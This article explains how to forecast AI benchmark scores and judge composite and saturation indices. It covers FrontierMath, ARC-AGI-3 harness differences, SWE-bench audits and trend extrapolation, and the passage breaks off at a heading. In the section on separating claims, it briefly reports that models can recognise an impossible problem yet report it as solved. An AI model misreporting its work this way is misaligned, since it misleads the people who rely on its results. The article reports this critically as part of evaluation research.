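# Forecasting AI benchmark scores and judging indices that combine them

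## Benchmark scores, saturation and composite indices: the basics

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may involve school arithmetic, research mathematics or bugs in real software. Developers or outside evaluators test each new model and publish its score, and over the years these scores form a record of progress. Forecasters use this record to estimate what the best model will score from a few months to about eighteen months ahead. Other researchers combine a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number, called a composite index. Forecasts and indices rely on the same few ideas, and one mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, can illustrate most of them.

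### From a task to a best score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, created FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. Mathematicians wrote several hundred unpublished problems for it, in four tiers of difficulty. Tier 4, the hardest, consists of problems that professors and postdocs designed as short research projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model submits a short piece of Python code that returns an answer, rather than a proof, and gets 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong or missing. Y.-H. He (2026), one of thirty people whom Epoch AI flew to Berkeley in May 2025 to invent Tier 4 problems, explains in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that asking for an exact answer avoids the slow and costly work of checking proofs by hand.

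Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of tasks. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems. Epoch AI published two as samples and kept 48 for scoring, so a model that solves 15 has an accuracy of 15/48, or 31%. Each problem is worth about 2 percentage points (60% is 10 points above 50%). With so few tasks, chance can noticeably affect the score. The usual standard error of an accuracy *s* on *n* tasks is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), or about 6 points for 19% on 48 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives this margin for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

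The score also depends on the harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and budget that evaluators use to run a model on a benchmark. Epoch AI's standard harness for FrontierMath lets a model run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time and use up to one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per problem. The model has to submit an answer when it reaches 660,000 tokens. Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out, and it re-ran only some recent strong models.

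A better harness can raise a score more than a new model can. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents built on Google's Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone had scored 19% on Tier 4. The agent system used largely the same model but had its own tools, up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, and it solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers itself, so the developers never saw them. Most of the 29-point gain must therefore come from how the agents organised the work and from the extra computation.

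The best score on a benchmark at a given date is the highest score that anyone has published for any model up to that date. If model *m* has score *s*ₘ and publication date *t*ₘ, the best score is

B(*t*) = max { *s*ₘ : *t*ₘ ≤ *t* }.

The top score on a benchmark is a running maximum over models, so it cannot fall as long as the tasks and grading stay the same. It stays flat until a new model beats it, then jumps. A model's results can also vary from run to run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems, but not the same six; together they solved eight. When many models' results vary like this, the top score is more likely than the others to come from a lucky run.

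The best score often appears alongside the share of problems that any model has ever solved on any run. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) put the best single run on FrontierMath at 29% and this pooled share at 57%. Epoch AI considers the pooled share more forward-looking, reasoning that later models will probably be able to reliably solve a problem that one model has solved once. A new record can still exceed the earlier pooled share. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, models had together solved 13 of the 48 problems (27%) before GPT-5.2 Pro's run. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those and four others, which raised the best score from 19% to 31%.

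### Saturation: the case of FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 came out on 11 July 2025. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), puts the best score at launch at about 5%. Manifold's prediction-market question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a more exact figure of 6.25%, recorded for OpenAI's o4-mini on launch day. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, rounds it to 6.3%. This score corresponds to three of 48 problems.

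| System | Problem set | Tier 4 score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | original | 6.25% | Manifold |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 19% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | original | 31% | Epoch AI |
| AI co-mathematician (May 2026) | original | 48% | *AI co-mathematician* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | corrected | 83.0% | QbitAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 90.2% | QbitAI |
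| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | corrected | 97.6% | QbitAI |

Part of the jump from 48% to 83% may come from corrections Epoch AI made to the problem set between the two scores rather than from better models, because a faulty answer key can mark a right answer wrong. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Two of those are public and don't count towards the score, so 97.6% means 40 correct answers out of 41. On the corrected set alone, the score still rose by almost 15 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The 97.6% figure comes from the model's developer, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98%.

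Another reason to be suspicious of these scores is that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 original problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. However, OpenAI's models did worse on the 28 problems it could see. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of them and 50% of the other 20, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 25% and 55% for GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 38% overall. With so few problems, the gap may only mean that the 20 were easier, but it doesn't support the idea that leaked answers drove the records.

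A benchmark is saturated when the top models score near the ceiling, the highest score attainable in practice, and researchers can no longer reliably tell them apart. QbitAI reports that Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, after Astra solved the one problem that no model had yet solved. Fourteen months earlier, Epoch AI had said that AI might be unable to solve some of the tier's problems for decades.

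### The logistic curve and the logit

A score cannot pass 100%, so a straight line through past scores must go wrong sooner or later. The common alternative is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. With time *t*, ceiling *L*, steepness *k* and midpoint *t*₀ (the date at which the score reaches half the ceiling), it has the form

*s*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))).

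When the ceiling is 100%, so that *L* = 1, a simple transformation straightens the curve. The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, and for a logistic curve it equals *k*(*t* − *t*₀), which is a straight line in time. A score of 20% becomes ln(0.25) = −1.39, a score of 50% becomes 0, and a score of 80% becomes ln(4) = 1.39. The steps from 20% to 50% and from 50% to 80% are thus equally long on the logit scale. One more step of that length leads only to about 94%. If a best score follows a logistic curve and takes six months to get from 20% to 50%, it needs six months for the next 30 points and then another six for the next 14. (Scores of exactly 0% and 100% have no finite logit, which is a nuisance with small benchmarks.)

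Logits make a logistic trend easy to draw, but they don't guarantee that progress will follow it, as Tier 4 shows. The best score rose from 6.25% in July 2025 to 48% in May 2026, or from −2.71 to −0.08 in logits, which is roughly 0.26 a month. Extending that line to September 2026 gives about 72%, or about 1 in logits. The score OpenAI published was 97.6%, or 3.7 in logits. The corrected problems and the changes of harness may explain some of the difference.

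### Why people forecast scores, and why they combine benchmarks

Good tests take a long time to write, so evaluators forecast scores to have the next test ready when models do too well on the current one. QbitAI says that each Tier 4 author spent several weeks on the research behind a problem. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) started with a set of 52 standard problems, and four models solved all of them. Because the best models had passed the 80% bound set in the study's protocol, the researchers froze that set and built a harder one.

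Forecasts of benchmark scores are also useful for policy. A government or company can write a rule that takes effect when models reach a stated score, such as a duty to tighten security or bring in outside reviewers, and a forecast then indicates how much time is left to prepare. Others want to know whether AI progress as a whole is speeding up. In Epoch AI's test on simulated data, a method that combines benchmarks detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. The simulation assumed one clean break in the trend, though, and Epoch AI notes that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

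A single benchmark can compare models only within a narrow range of difficulty. If two models both score near 0%, or both near 100%, the test cannot show which is better, even if they differ greatly in ability. Epoch AI puts the typical time to saturation at one to three years. In its data on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Meta's LLaMA-7B scored 11% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92%, both in early 2023. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, the same GPT-4 scored 1%, while GPT-5 reached 91% in August 2025. GPT-5 scored only 27% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a third mathematics benchmark. GSM8K is therefore too easy for comparing GPT-5 with its rivals, and FrontierMath would have been too hard for comparing the models of 2023. But GPT-4 took both of the easier tests and GPT-5 took both of the harder ones, and a statistician can use such overlaps to place all these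 models on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's composite index, is based on this principle.

Small benchmarks stop separating models reliably before scores reach the maximum. On the engineering study's harder set of 25 problems, seven models solved between 22 and 25. A model that solved 23 could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 75% to 98%, so the order of those seven means very little.

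### Three claims to keep apart

People who discuss benchmark forecasts tend to conflate three claims: that a benchmark will saturate, that models will become more capable in general, and that they will become more useful in practice. Evidence for one does not establish the others.

A forecast that a benchmark will saturate can be checked against scores on that benchmark alone. A claim about general capability needs evidence of gains across many kinds of task, because developers can tune a model to one benchmark without improving it elsewhere. Models also differ in their strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, computed separate versions of the ECI for different fields. Astra, which saturated Tier 4, set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

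Benchmark scores are further still from measuring usefulness in practice. The *AI co-mathematician* paper, which reports a record score of its own, acknowledges that such benchmarks test final answers to curated problems, not whether a system can work with a colleague to abandon a bad approach, or stop and report that it is unsure. The engineering study found a fault of this kind that accuracy on solvable problems does not reveal. Models can identify a problem as impossible and still report it as solved.

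Even an expert can overgeneralize from a benchmark score. Y.-H. He concludes from the rise in Tier 4 scores from nearly zero to about 90% that AI can now solve the generic research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time, provided it is well defined. The score covers only a few dozen problems with known answers that a computer can check, so it does not support his conclusion. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, asking for formal proofs or disproofs on a nominal budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. This does not refute the 90% figure either, because Adamczewski and Bloom chose their problems for interest and difficulty from among those that mathematicians had failed to settle. Typical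 research problems probably fall somewhere between the two sets, and neither score gives the success rate on them.

### The order of work

A forecaster should first define the quantity to be forecast: which version of the benchmark, whose harness, a single run or a pooled count, and by what date. A decent example is Manifold's question about the best Tier 4 accuracy on Epoch AI's site as of 31 December 2025, with one attempt per problem. The forecaster then extrapolates from past scores and assigns probabilities to the possible results, since a single number doesn't show how wrong it may be. Manifold's traders at one point gave a 50% chance to a result between 10% and 20%, and a 28% chance to the band above. Next, the forecaster checks the method against outcomes as they arrive and in backtests, which hide the later data, forecast them from the earlier data and measure the error. The forecaster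 should combine benchmarks into an index last, because a changed harness or a faulty answer key missed at the start will distort the index as well.

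## Stating exactly which score is being forecast and where it can stop

A forecast of the best score on ARC-AGI-3 needs to specify which harness counts. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how AI systems cope with unfamiliar problems. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists 62.7% for Astra on one harness and 99.9% on another, for the same games and on the same day. A forecast of 65% for September 2026 would therefore be about 2 points too high on the first harness and 35 points too low on the second.

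The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface and lets it carry forward any notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter harness adds two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning on both of these features raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with only a sixth of the output tokens. Without them, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game afresh on every move. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's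 own runs of Astra support the same conclusion.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousand dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

On the Standard harness, changing only the effort setting moves Astra's score by 45 points, and Astra scores lower at low effort than at none. On the Provider Adapter, the effort setting moves the score by about 3 points.

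Mixing scores from the two harnesses also distorts the apparent pace of progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a huge jump, but it is more than a third of the scale short of the maximum.

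The harness a forecast should name depends on the forecast's purpose. A ranking of developers should probably use the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies on equal terms. A rule about what the public can do with a model should probably use the settings OpenAI recommends, which are the ones its customers use. ARC Prize has said that it will report both from now on, with labels. Someone writing a question in August could not have known that, so a careful question writer also specifies how to treat a harness that the organisers add later.

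### The terms of the question

Scores published under the same benchmark name can come from different sets of tasks. Epoch AI notes that some published FrontierMath scores use 180 problems and others use 290. OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, changes continuously. A July 2025 update altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth of them rely on live web data. According to Epoch AI, this makes scores from different months hard to compare.

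Smaller differences in the task set may not matter much. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues, mostly bug reports, from twelve open-source Python projects. A model reads the issue and changes the code, and it passes if the project's tests, which it cannot see, then succeed. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. Leaving out those 16 could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and Epoch AI expects the real effect to be far smaller.

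The harness can matter much more. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different harness. Epoch AI overhauled its harness in February 2026, and scores improved significantly. A forecast made in January of the best score on Epoch AI's site therefore implicitly included a forecast of how Epoch AI's software would change.

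Forecasters should also specify the budget and the number of attempts. The Manifold question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* accepts a result only if the computation cost no more than paying a human to do the same work. This is a fair limit, but someone has to guess how long a mathematician would need. The question also excludes pass@k, which gives a model credit if any of its k attempts is right. Judges may adjust or disqualify scores inflated by training on the test problems, which leaves a good deal to their discretion. A benchmark with its own fixed budget removes much of this uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes one that also fixes its list of problems as those still open in August 2026.

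The same model can receive different scores from different reporters. OpenAI announced roughly 25% on FrontierMath for its model o3, while the highest score in Epoch AI's tests was about 18.7%. In a 2025 forecasting survey, participants saw OpenAI's figure as the starting point, but the organisers settled the question with Epoch AI's. On the corrected Tier 4, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) gives 88% for Claude Fable 5, and QbitAI later gave 90.2%. With 41 scored problems, these are 36 and 37 correct answers, a trivial difference unless a forecasting question depends on whether any model reaches 90%.

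A question with a deadline also needs a rule for information that arrives after the deadline. The survey's organisers first settled the OSWorld question at 66.3% and later raised the figure to 72.6%. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems and adjusted the scores of models it had tested months before. The question's wording should specify whether scores count as first published or as later corrected.

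A usable question about FrontierMath might then be "What is the highest accuracy that Epoch AI's site will show on 31 March 2027 for any model in a single run on the private problems in version 2 of Tiers 1–3, using the standard harness? Corrections made after that date don't count." The wording is clumsy, but it means that people who give different answers are forecasting the same number.

Questions about thresholds also need to define the threshold. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-3 could mean 100%, since ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, or about 48%, OpenAI's estimate of the average human tester's score. The two figures are compatible because the score depends on how many actions a player takes as well as whether the player finishes. "Saturated" is at least as ambiguous and needs a definition too.

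### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure saturation. Here too, a benchmark counts as saturated only if its top scores are indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. The definition leaves out human performance because a test can still separate models that have all passed the human level.

Their index starts from the five highest scores, *s*₁ down to *s*₅. The first step is to take the spread between the best and the fifth:

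Δ = *s*₁ − *s*₅.

The next step is to estimate how much of that spread chance could produce. For a score *s* on a test of *n* items, they use the familiar standard error, but with a reduced number of items:

SE(*s*) = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*_eff), where *n*_eff = *n*^α.

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and they set it to 0.5, so that a test of 400 items counts as if it had √400 = 20. They do this because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the raw number, the largest ones would have such tiny standard errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then

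SE_Δ = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/*n*_eff).

Dividing the spread by this error gives the normalised range, *R* = Δ/SE_Δ, and the saturation index is

*S* = exp(−*R*²).

If the five models have identical scores, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. As the spread grows relative to the noise, *S* falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call *S* very low below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high from 0.9 up.

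Suppose the best model scores 0.90 and the fifth 0.86 on a test of 400 items, a spread of 0.04. With α = 0.5, the standard error of the difference is √((0.09 + 0.1204)/20), or about 0.103, so *R* is 0.39 and *S* is about 0.86 (high). With α = 1, all 400 items count, so the standard error falls to 0.023, *R* rises to 1.74 and *S* drops to about 0.05 (low). With α = 0, *S* would be 0.99, so the same five models on the same test can fall into three different categories depending on α.

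The labels can also mislead. By the usual 95% criterion, which Akhtar and colleagues also state, two scores differ reliably only if *R* exceeds 1.96, which corresponds to an *S* of about 0.02. In the example with α = 1, *R* is 1.74, so the test cannot reliably separate the first model from the fifth, yet saturation is still labelled low. For a "high" value, the top five scores must lie within about 0.6 standard errors of one another, which is much closer than they need to be to count as statistically indistinguishable, and those standard errors are inflated when α is 0.5.

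When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, the ranking of benchmarks stayed largely intact, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% did. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by how crowded they are than for deciding whether a particular one has saturated. A forecast question about whether *S* will be above 0.7 must also state α and the number of models.

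### What the study found on 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them from the release reports of large developers. With α at 0.5, 29 showed high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years. That trend alone was not statistically significant, but in a regression that considered many properties together, age and test set size had the most consistent links to saturation.

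The result on size deserves some suspicion because part of the association is built into the formula. The number of items enters the index through *n*_eff, so for a given spread, a larger test automatically gets a lower *S*. The practical advice that Akhtar and colleagues draw from the result still holds, since more items reduce noise and help to separate close models.

Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts did seem to last longer than others of comparable age. Public and private test sets showed similar saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Keeping a test private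 may still slow saturation and help prevent models from learning the answers, so this result is not a good reason to publish a private test.

Forecasters also can't use the index to judge how close models are to the ceiling. It was meant to capture this as well as crowding, but it uses the best score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. Five models that all score between 20% and 21% on 400 items would get an *S* of 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because the models cluster well below the highest score the test allows. They treat it as possibly temporary. In their slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in ARC Prize's series, as an example of a plateau that a new kind of model can end.

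A forecaster needs to distinguish stagnation from saturation because a stagnant benchmark may have 80 points left to gain and a saturated one almost none, yet *S* can be equally high for both. A long plateau doesn't prove that a ceiling exists, either. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that some tasks have an inherent ceiling because their instructions don't fully determine the right answer. He defines this ceiling as the fraction of the uncertainty about the desired output that the input can resolve. The fraction is 1 for a fully specified sum and lower for a short story, since much depends on the reader's taste. Reusing the saturation index, he shows that top scores on most writing benchmarks are crowded together well below the maximum, while those on crowded mathematics benchmarks are nearly perfect. This fits his theory, but it would also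 fit ordinary stagnation, in which current models share a weakness that later ones will overcome, so the forecaster needs evidence about the ceiling beyond the top scores.

### Estimating a ceiling from faulty tasks

Such evidence usually comes from checking the tasks. Let *f* be the share of tasks that are faulty, for instance because the answer key is wrong, and let *q* be the share of these that the best model passes anyway. If the model also solves every sound task, it scores

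*L* = (1 − *f*) + *fq*.

The quick estimate sets *q* to zero, so a benchmark with 10% faulty tasks has a ceiling of 90%. This is sensible for some kinds of fault but not others, as the coding benchmarks show.

The share of tasks that at least one model has solved is a lower bound on the highest achievable score, because those tasks are evidently solvable (leaving aside undeserved passes). The highest achievable score may be much higher. After GPT-5 Pro's runs, Epoch AI counted nine Tier 4 problems (19%) that at least one model had solved. Astra's 97.6% on the corrected set confirms that 19% was not the limit.

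Epoch AI reported that 87% of SWE-bench Verified tasks had been solved at least once in its own runs. Brand and Denain instead estimated the ceiling from the share of faulty tasks. They found 85 tasks, or 17%, that none of the five best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid, because the description was unclear or the tests were too restrictive. If the same proportion holds for all the unsolved tasks, about 6% of the benchmark is faulty. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved raises the estimate to 10%. They gave a range of 5–10%, which implies a ceiling of 90–95% if no model can pass a faulty task.

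OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined whether the models or the tasks were holding back the best score, which had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The most common fault was a test that required details the task never mentioned. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any working solution that gave the function another name failed. Other tests checked for features outside the description, such as three repairs when only one was requested.

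Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% is 82, or 16% of the benchmark. Setting *q* to zero gives a ceiling of about 84%, 3 points above the best score at the time. A forecaster who read the audit that February had good reason to expect the best score to rise little further.

Four months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, according to van Weelie (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Digital Applied (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, describes this score as an average over five trials. The same source gives 88.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Both models passed the 84% ceiling, and Fable 5 reached the top of Brand and Denain's range.

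Fable 5's score of 95% on 500 tasks means it failed 25. Even if all 25 were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had faulted, it passed the other 57. On this benchmark, *q* was therefore at least 57/82, or about 0.7, rather than zero.

A strong model might pass a test that demands something the task never mentions by guessing the missing detail from the style of the surrounding code. The reviewers may also have been too strict in calling some tasks nearly impossible. The more worrying possibility is that the model has seen the solution, since the code and its repairs are public. OpenAI found signs of this in every model it probed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included the parameter that the hidden tests required, which it recalled from a later version of the software. Claude Opus 4.5 could quote a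 comment from a human repair word for word.

Fable 5's score alone isn't enough to determine how much each explanation contributed. Scores can exceed an audited ceiling, so a forecast should leave some probability above it. Points above that ceiling are weak evidence of skill, because a sound solution often would not have earned them. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but soon had to withdraw the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Simply subtracting those tasks from 100% would put the ceiling at about 70%, but the best score was already about 10 points higher.

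Some of these faults raise scores, because a test that checks too little lets an incomplete repair pass. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the benchmark's tasks broken, including 9.4% where lenient tests were the main problem. Setting those aside leaves about 25% broken and a ceiling of 75%, which is still below the 80.3% score. Models must therefore also pass a fair number of tasks with other faults. An audit that examines only failures, as both audits of SWE-bench Verified did, will miss lenient tests.

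### FrontierMath before and after correction

On FrontierMath a model is much less likely to match a wrong answer key, because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions that it has almost no chance of hitting by luck. So *q* should be close to zero for problems with a wrong key, and each percentage point of such problems should lower the ceiling by nearly one point.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much of Tiers 1–3 the models available at the time could solve with unlimited attempts. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run. The share it had solved at least once rose to 35% after two runs, 39% after four, 43% after eight, 45% after sixteen and 46% after thirty-two. Each doubling added about 1 point less than the one before, so GPT-5's total seemed likely to stay below 50%. Together, all the models had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI added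 7 points for problems that more runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system with web search, might solve, and about 6 for all other models, which gave an upper estimate of 70%.

Epoch AI then split the remaining 30% into faulty problems and sound ones that current models can't solve. It had originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, but it assumed 10% to be cautious. That left 20% sound problems.

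The assumption was not nearly cautious enough. After the AI-assisted review of 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5. Together with the changes to Tier 4, that is 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. If models could not have scored on any of the 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1–3, the highest possible score on the old version of those tiers would have been 57%, the same as the share that had ever been solved as of October 2025. The match may be a coincidence, since some faulty problems probably still gave credit for a correct answer, and there is no evidence that the unsolved problems were the faulty ones. But it suggests that part of the flattening in GPT-5's repeated runs came from the problem set rather than the model.

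In the January regrading, for example, the fault in one of the two Tier 4 problems was in Epoch AI's grader. Five OpenAI model configurations had already solved that problem without getting credit, which extrapolating from past scores could not have detected.

Digital Applied reports that the corrected set raised scores across the board but left the order of the models broadly intact. The correction therefore mattered little for comparing models or predicting which company would lead. Forecasts of the score itself needed a new baseline and ceiling, and any curve fitted to the old scores with the old ceiling had to be refitted.

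### Scores that can exceed 100%

Some benchmarks have no natural maximum of 100%. For example, RE-Bench, from the research organisation METR, contains seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, such as speeding up code or improving a small language model. Each problem has its own measure of success, so METR converts the results to a common scale, where 0 means no improvement over the starting code and 1 means the baseline level set by human experts. The benchmark score is the average over the seven problems.

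Scores can therefore exceed 1, which is only a reference point. Epoch AI lists an estimated theoretical maximum for each task: 1.36, 2.53, 1.25, 1.81, 2.51, 1.8 and 1.48. Their average is 1.82, and no model should be able to exceed it if the estimates are right. Some participants in the 2025 survey still forecast higher scores. They may have distrusted the estimates, but Epoch AI suspects from their written reasons that they hadn't considered a limit, even though the survey's background material included the figures.

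A model can also average above 1 without beating the experts on most tasks. For example, a model that reached the maximum on the two tasks with the most headroom and scored only 0.6 on each of the other five would average about 1.15. The best published score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, for Gemini 3 Pro.

Even the figure of 1.82 depends on which tasks the evaluators run. Gemini 3 Pro's score covers only five of the seven, so the maximum for that run could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two were missing. To express RE-Bench scores as fractions of the maximum, a forecaster first needs to know which tasks they cover.

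## Extrapolating a benchmark's own scores over time

The simplest way to forecast a benchmark's best score is to assume that the score will keep rising as it has so far. This requires only a list of dated scores and a reason to think the rise will last a few more months, not a theory of how AI models improve. There are four decent reasons to expect the rise to last, though each can fail.

### Why a trend might last, and what would end it

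One reason to expect a trend to continue is that it has lasted until now. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's law to forecasters who know nothing about the process behind a trend. Under this law, a trend should last about as long again as it already has. In a simple version, a trend that has run for *T* years has an *x*/(*T* + *x*) chance of ending within the next *x* years. The essay dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so *T* is seven years and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

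For an eighteen-month forecast, the same formula gives an 18% chance of a break in the trend. If a forecaster dates the trend from the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, it has only about two years of history, and the chance rises to 43%. For a benchmark with one year of scores, the chance is 60%. The law is a useful check on overconfidence, but the result depends heavily on the chosen starting date.

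New training methods are the most likely cause of a break in the trend, and they can either speed up progress or slow it down. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump on three of four measures and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) takes up a large share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the rest. At Anthropic, the pace seems to have increased. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined the company's internal data and found that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the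 published report, so outsiders cannot verify much of this.

Regular releases are another reason to expect a trend to continue, since the best score rises whenever any one company beats the record. METR's data include nine models from June 2024 to November 2025 that were at the frontier when they came out, or about one every two months. The longest gap between them was three and a half months. A six-month forecast therefore covers perhaps three new records and doesn't depend too much on any single release.

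This regularity ends if companies pause development or keep their strongest models private. Evaluators can also fall behind, so the best published score can stay the same while models improve. METR's running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as unmeasured.

Developers also work to raise scores on prominent benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting to outdo each other on METR's measure. Epoch AI's study offers some indirect evidence that this attention affects how fast scores rise. The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused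 on. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. A trend that depends on developers' attention may end when they move to another test, as OpenAI did when it stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified.

The last reason is the shape of the S-curve. Suppose a benchmark has a few easy tasks, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones, and models improve at a steady pace. The score rises slowly while they solve the easy tasks, quickly while they solve the middling ones, and slowly again when only the hardest remain. A best score between about 20% and 80% is therefore likely to rise a lot in a year. The argument fails if the tasks fall into two clusters, one easy and one very hard, because the score then stalls halfway. It also fails if the ceiling is much lower than the forecaster thinks.

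### From dated scores to a forecast

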